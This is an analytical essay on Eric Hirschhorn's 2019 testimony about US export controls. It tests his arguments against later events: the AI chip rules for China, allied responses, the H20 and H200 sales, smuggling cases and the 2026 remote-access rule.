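Hirschhorn helped shape the law. Congress was also rewriting the rules for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. The original bill would have required CFIUS to draw up its own list of sensitive technologies. Hirschhorn told the Senate Banking Committee that he "and others" had persuaded the bill's sponsors to drop the idea. He argued that CFIUS had no expertise in export controls and that its list would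 have been similar but not identical to the existing ones. A company could then have faced different definitions of a sensitive technology when selling products and when selling shares. He thought Congress should strengthen the export control system instead, and it did so by passing ECRA alongside the CFIUS law.

Any technology that BIS identifies as emerging or foundational also counts as a "critical technology" for CFIUS when it reviews foreign investment. In 2019, under a CFIUS pilot programme, foreign investors in 27 industries had to declare certain deals involving such technologies 45 days in advance, or risk a fine of up to the value of the deal. A badly drafted BIS definition could therefore discourage investment as well as exports.

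### Too early or too late

Hirschhorn supported the aim of the new provisions but doubted that they would "yield significant results". An emerging technology may have no settled uses, which makes it hard to write a rule that exporters can follow and courts can enforce. Commerce can't simply order companies not to send "advanced materials technology" to China, he said, because nobody would know which materials it meant. He quoted a Supreme Court decision from the previous month: "a vague law is no law at all". He proposed watching new technologies closely and controlling particular military or intelligence applications as soon as officials could describe them. By his account, the government had been doing this for decades.

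Hirschhorn thought foundational technologies were difficult to control because they had already spread. His main example was older types of computer chip. He argued that cutting off a product China could buy elsewhere might hurt American companies and workers more than it hurt China.

This argument depends on what "foundational" means, and ECRA does not define the word. Hirschhorn assumed it meant widely available technologies, and said he had heard the executive branch agreed. He asked officials to find foundational technologies that were useful to China, essential to American security and not widely available elsewhere. By his definition, there could hardly be any. Daly read the term more usefully, as a broad field that might contain a few advanced technologies worth controlling. He suggested gallium nitride, a semiconductor material, as a candidate.

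BIS had started with the emerging category. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, robotics and hypersonics, and received about 230 comments. It said it would control only narrow parts of these fields. In May 2019 it added five technologies to the Commerce Control List, among them underwater listening devices and cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Wassenaar members had already agreed to control all five. Hirschhorn noted that these controls had not, strictly speaking, gone through ECRA's new procedure, but he suspected they were typical of what would follow.

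The five controls were narrow and multilateral, as he preferred. He doubted that ECRA's own procedure would produce results, and these controls provide little evidence either way because they came from Wassenaar.

### Should controls serve economic competition?

Senator Mike Crapo, the committee's chairman, asked whether export controls should also counter Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to build up its high-technology industries. Hirschhorn called the idea "tempting" but thought it might be self-defeating. He agreed that Chinese subsidies distort markets and put American companies at a disadvantage. But American controls since the Second World War had served military security and foreign policy, and he believed allies had been willing to join them for that reason.

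Allies had long suspected that Washington was seeking a commercial advantage and that American exporters did not bear their full share of the cost. Hirschhorn said administrations of both parties had truthfully denied the first charge. He argued that if the government openly adopted economic aims, it would confirm the suspicion and lose the cooperation that makes controls work. Some people thought allies would follow if the United States went first, but he doubted it.

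Daly thought China had changed the problem. The 14 fields in BIS's notice overlapped with the industries in Made in China 2025, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aimed to feed its technology industry into its defence industry. He cited figures from the research firm Rhodium Group showing that state-owned funds had supplied an average of 21 percent of Chinese venture investment in the United States between 2000 and 2017, and 41 percent in 2018. He believed many of these investors were acting for the state rather than for profit. He thought the United States should sometimes act alone if allies would not cooperate, especially where it controlled a "choke point".

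Hirschhorn and Daly were closer than this suggests. Daly told the Senate Banking Committee that controls should address the parts of China's plan that raised national security or foreign policy concerns, which Hirschhorn's approach already allowed. Daly also knew of anecdotal evidence that tight controls had helped foreign competitors. They disagreed mainly over how much of China's civilian industry counts as a military concern. Hirschhorn had recognised that civilian and military industry overlap when he defended the policy behind the Lycoming refusal. The wider the overlap, the harder it is to keep economic aims out of a security control. But Hirschhorn's point about allies still holds, because they have to be convinced that the military concern is genuine.

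### Foreign students and open research

Hirschhorn's 2020 CSIS paper, *Foreign Students and Technology Transfer*, covers another way technology can reach other countries, through foreign students. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people who have received or applied for asylum.

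Much of what universities do is exempt. Commerce's rules do not cover what universities teach in standard catalogue courses and the associated teaching laboratories, even if the technology is on the control list. They also exclude published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. That exclusion goes back to President Reagan's directive that the government should classify research it wanted to protect.

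The exclusion ends when a sponsor or contract restricts the results. A student can therefore learn a technique in a listed course without a licence but may need one to work with the same technology on a company's confidential project. Hirschhorn had told the Senate Banking Committee the year before that the problems arose in graduate students' work on funded projects, and that some universities seemed to think export controls applied only to businesses.

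He illustrated how open the system is with a story from his legal career. He was an expert witness for an East German physicist charged with espionage. The physicist was free on bail and one day missed his daily call to a probation officer. An FBI agent was ready to close Boston's airport, but the physicist's lawyer found him by calling the MIT library and having him paged.

By 2020 Hirschhorn thought this openness carried more risk than it once had. He wrote that the United States had never before faced a country trying so systematically, "by fair or foul means", to get its technology. In 2000 about 40,000 Chinese students were abroad, and only a handful went home afterwards. In 2018, according to Chinese government figures he cited, 662,100 were abroad and 73 percent of them returned. Visa checks were a poor way to screen students, because consular officers could refuse a student on technology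 grounds only if they expected a specific breach of export law. Refusing all students in certain fields would keep out many who posed no threat.

He called closing the door to foreign students "foolish and self-defeating", but he hesitated to offer a solution. Instead he asked universities and the government to consider whether to narrow or refine the exemption for catalogue courses, whether to make visa checks more robust, and whether intelligence agencies could supply more information about applicants. He also warned that the First Amendment might limit any new restriction on sharing knowledge.

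His own objection to unilateral controls would apply to narrowing the course exemption. If a university in another country teaches the same material, a Chinese student can study there instead, and the United States loses the tuition and perhaps a future scientist. The case for restricting confidential project work is stronger, since the student may have no other way to get the information.

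## How does his reasoning about chips for China compare with events since 2022?

Hirschhorn was right in 2019 that chip controls would be hard to make effective and would need allies. But he was wrong to say that China could not legally buy the most advanced chips. Chinese companies were then buying leading AI processors from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, and continued to do so until 2022. The evidence is more mixed on his argument that unilateral controls mainly send buyers to other suppliers.

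Web and news searches for Hirschhorn's name found no comment from him on Nvidia or on the chip controls that began in October 2022. Later events can be used to test the arguments he made in 2019, but not to infer what he thinks of the later rules.

### What he said about chips in 2019

Hirschhorn testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 18 July 2019 that China wanted two kinds of chip. It wanted cutting-edge chips for military purposes, he said, but those were under "tight, multilateral controls" and China could not obtain them legally. It also wanted large volumes of chips that were several generations old, mainly for consumer products. The international control groups no longer saw much military use in older chips, and had relaxed or all but dropped the restrictions on them.

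The United States could bring back its own controls on the older chips, but Hirschhorn thought it "far from certain" that allies would do the same. China preferred American technology because it was the most reliable, but would buy elsewhere if it had to.

He did not rule out a ban. He told the senators, "I am not saying we should not do this," but he didn't want them to underestimate how difficult it would be to do effectively. That remark is not in his prepared statement, so the statement reads as more hostile to a ban than he was in person.

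### Were cutting-edge chips really out of reach?

Hirschhorn's claim about cutting-edge chips was wrong for AI processors. Nvidia openly sold the V100, its leading AI chip in 2019, to Chinese companies, and later sold them its successor, the A100. The Commerce Department did not restrict the A100 and the faster H100 until 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The 2019 control lists included some specialised chips, such as those built to survive radiation, but had no threshold designed to cover AI processors.

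His reasoning was stronger for the machines that make chips. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already controlled advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines, has never shipped one to China. Hirschhorn may also have been thinking of chips with an established military use.

The error points to a weakness in his general method. He wanted the government to watch a new technology and control particular military applications once it could describe them. But an AI processor has no particular application. A company can use the same chip to recommend videos or to train a system that helps an army. By the time officials can describe the military use, the buyer may already own thousands of the chips.

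### Buchanan's case for controlling hardware

Ben Buchanan, who testified beside Hirschhorn, came closer to anticipating the later rules. He told the Senate Banking Committee that modern AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, and asked which of them export controls could restrict.

Hirschhorn thought export controls would do little to protect data, because companies already have good reasons to guard what they collect, and classification and contracts protect it better. He thought algorithms were even harder to control, because researchers usually post their advances online and decades of experience had shown that government attempts to stop the export of computer code were "usually futile".

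Computing power was different because it depends on physical goods. It had also become much more important. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used for the leading AI systems grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Buchanan concluded that any useful controls would be on hardware, and probably on the equipment that makes specialised AI chips. He agreed with Hirschhorn that they would work only if allies took part, since much of the engineering expertise was outside the United States.

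### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced controls much like the ones Buchanan had described. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau under President Biden, discussed them three weeks later in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS said the controls were meant to limit China's development, purchase, production and use of chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers.

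The rules required a licence for a chip that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that kept most of the computing power but exchanged data more slowly. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need to work quickly, and to more chipmaking equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains.

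The A800 shows a drawback of the precise rules Hirschhorn wanted, because a manufacturer that knows the exact limits can design a product that falls just below them. Regulators can revise the limits, but the manufacturer can sell the redesigned chip in the meantime.

The October 2022 rules were unilateral controls, which Hirschhorn generally opposed. But leading AI processors in 2022 largely met the tests he had set for controlling a foundational technology, above all because China could not easily get them elsewhere. American companies designed them, and the factories in Taiwan that made them relied on American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule could apply to those factories too. His comparison of unilateral controls to damming half a river fits poorly when one country can block most of the supply.

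The rules also departed from the system Hirschhorn had run by targeting particular countries. In *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, from May 2023, Wolf, his former colleague at BIS, called the new controls novel because they responded to strategic threats from China and Russia. The "classical" controls were "country-agnostic." Groups of governments agreed on them, and they mostly covered items with a more direct connection to weapons.

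Wolf did not present this as a mistake. In a later statement, *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, he recalled telling a congressional commission in September 2021 that effective export control policy needed a coherent account of current security aims. He thought the government had since largely provided one. Hirschhorn's 2019 testimony also supported denying China military technology, but through controls on particular applications.

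### Did allies follow?

Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important foreign makers of chipmaking equipment, tightened their own rules within a year. Japan's new controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023. In September the Dutch government began requiring licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines as well.

The Biden administration justified its controls on military grounds, so the Japanese and Dutch decisions to impose their own are consistent with Hirschhorn's view that allies cooperate when they accept the security rationale. But those decisions weaken the argument for always getting allies' agreement first, because both countries acted only after the United States did and might have taken longer otherwise.

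Because the United States acted first, Chinese chipmakers had time to stock up on foreign equipment before the allied rules took effect, and ASML's sales to China rose sharply in 2023. This is the leakage Hirschhorn warned about, though it was partly temporary.

In 2019, Senator Kyrsten Sinema asked Hirschhorn whether the Trump administration's trade policies and rhetoric might damage its goodwill with allies. He told the Senate Banking Committee that he was "of two minds". Governments usually follow their own interests, he said, and would cooperate despite "rude treatment" if they saw an advantage in it. But he thought poor treatment could well make an ally less willing to cooperate in some cases.

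Hirschhorn's testimony dealt with persuading allies, but even a willing ally needs the legal power to match an American rule. The Republic of Agora (2025) carried a survey of whether governments, including those of Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could adopt controls like the American ones.

### Have the controls held China back?

Estevez defends the controls but doesn't claim they will stop China for good. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, an interview he gave after leaving office, he said there was "a time limit on how good these controls are going to be". He expected China to spend heavily on getting around them. On this view, the controls give the United States and its allies more time to stay ahead.

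Matthew Borman spoke for Commerce about the night vision dispute in 2002 and was still defending its licensing work two decades later. By June 2025 he had left BIS, and he said the chip restrictions had slowed China's efforts to produce the most advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). He also urged careful calibration of any new controls.

Critics say that the controls have sped up the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. Two years after BIS expanded the rules, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative advocacy group, argued in The Hill that China had responded with more than $150 billion in subsidies. He also argued that Huawei had come back stronger, with a larger share of its home market and a growing AI business in developing countries. USCBC, a lobby group for about 270 American companies that do business in China, said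 in comments on the rules of December 2024 and January 2025 that revenue from China pays for advanced work in the United States.

This argument resembles what Hirschhorn said about machine tools and thermal imaging, and it has the same weakness. China was subsidising its chip industry long before October 2022, and Hirschhorn had discussed Made in China 2025 three years earlier. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, but nobody can say how much of the spending would have happened without them.

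Evidence on Huawei's progress is mixed. In July 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Commerce citing a reported US estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Yet by December, according to a second letter from the committee (2025), White House officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei's system links 384 processors and Nvidia's links 72, so Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's performance. Chinese buyers do have an alternative to Nvidia, as Hirschhorn would have predicted, but in 2025 Huawei's chips were scarcer and individually much weaker.

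His warning about older chips remains mostly untested because the American controls largely did not cover them. Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of BIS when Hirschhorn testified, blamed the government for not acting sooner. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Is Late to Export Controls for Legacy Chips* (2023), she said "Shame on us" for underestimating China's capacity to innovate. Hirschhorn had instead seen the delay as a reason to doubt new controls.

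The same report notes that the chip industry had asked BIS for targeted, multilateral rules and warned that foreign companies might stop using American parts to avoid the cost of compliance. Foreign manufacturers had done that under the old "see-through" rule for munitions.

### Selling the H20 and H200

The Trump administration partly reversed the policy in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the 2023 limits. The administration blocked its sale in April, changed its mind in July and agreed in August to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The House Select Committee on the CCP asked Commerce how it would keep the chips from units linked to the Chinese military, and how much the chips could improve the military's AI if diverted.

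On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules on 13 January 2026 to review applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says the sales are meant "to strengthen national security".

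Supporters of the sales argue they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Hirschhorn's 2019 reasoning partly supports this, since he thought lost sales weaken American industry and strengthen foreign competitors. Estevez called the argument "specious" in his interview with The Wire China. He said China would use American chips until it could make its own, as it had repeatedly done with other technologies.

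The payments are harder to reconcile with Hirschhorn's objection to bargaining with export controls. A government that takes a share of the revenue will also find it harder to assure allies that it has no commercial motive.

China did not rush to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had yet to sell any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Four months after Trump's decision, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said that Nvidia had sold none. He said Beijing was making it hard for companies to get permission because it wanted to support Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*. Nvidia said it had received orders.

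Hirschhorn spoke of China as a single buyer that preferred American goods. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but their government was willing to make them go without it. Relaxing a control may therefore protect American sales less than he assumed, at least once the other government has decided to replace the product.

### Smuggling and remote access

Hirschhorn's most relevant remarks on smuggling concerned Hong Kong. In January 2017, his last month in office, BIS issued a rule requiring exporters of certain sensitive items to Hong Kong to first obtain a copy of a Hong Kong import licence, or a statement from its government that they didn't need one. He told the Senate Banking Committee in 2019 that he did not know whether the rule was working well. He urged continued vigilance over goods passing through Hong Kong, but said this was possible only if BIS had enough resources.

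AI chips have since taken similar routes through Southeast Asia. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department about Megaspeed, a data centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of American chips. Cotton (2025) described it as a spin-off from a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) reported that federal investigators were examining whether Megaspeed had helped China get advanced chips. Nvidia had said it found no evidence of diversion.

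The next alleged scheme involved servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer. On 23 March 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick asking him to pause and review licences for Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, said the defendants had allegedly sold customers in China servers with H200 chips, without a licence, and others with the more advanced B200, which no one may export to China. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). BIS had made a similar mistake with ZTE, when it accepted the company's promises about discipline without checking them.

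These cases weaken one of Hirschhorn's arguments for allowing exports, that the United States can see where American products go but not where foreign ones do. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies. The government therefore knows little about who ends up using these chips unless someone checks.

Officials disagree about how hard Commerce has tried. Peters said in February 2026 that the government was increasing its efforts against smuggling. But *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (CBS News, 2026) reports that former Commerce officials alleged the department had failed to act on evidence. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said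 in November he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. The former officials' claims are still allegations, but Bessent was criticising his own administration. The thin staffing Hirschhorn complained about years earlier may explain some missed cases, but it would not explain a decision to ignore known evidence.

Chinese companies may have been able to use advanced chips without smuggling them. In June 2026 The Edge Singapore reported a dispute among Trump officials over possible loopholes that may have let companies such as Alibaba legally buy servers with Nvidia's best chips in most countries outside China. A company can also rent computing power from a foreign data centre without owning the chips.

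BIS addressed both diversion and renting with a new rule on 16 November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with the head of Megaspeed. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days to get a licence. Online shopping and social media companies can still rent computing power for their recommendation systems.

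The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if they meet reporting requirements. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

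Hirschhorn's 2017 rule relied on paperwork from Hong Kong's government, so the new rule is a much more demanding version of the same idea. BIS was still closing gaps four years after the first rules, which supports his warning that a chip control is hard to make effective. But the new rule relies on threats to other governments, whereas he preferred persuasion, and its success will depend on whether those governments help to enforce it.

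BIS also put the rule into effect on publication and took public comments for 60 days afterward, whereas Hirschhorn had wanted the comments to come first. If the rule is too broad, or misses an obvious way around it, BIS will find out after companies have started to apply it. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that Commerce was putting more emphasis on enforcement and engaging less with industry.
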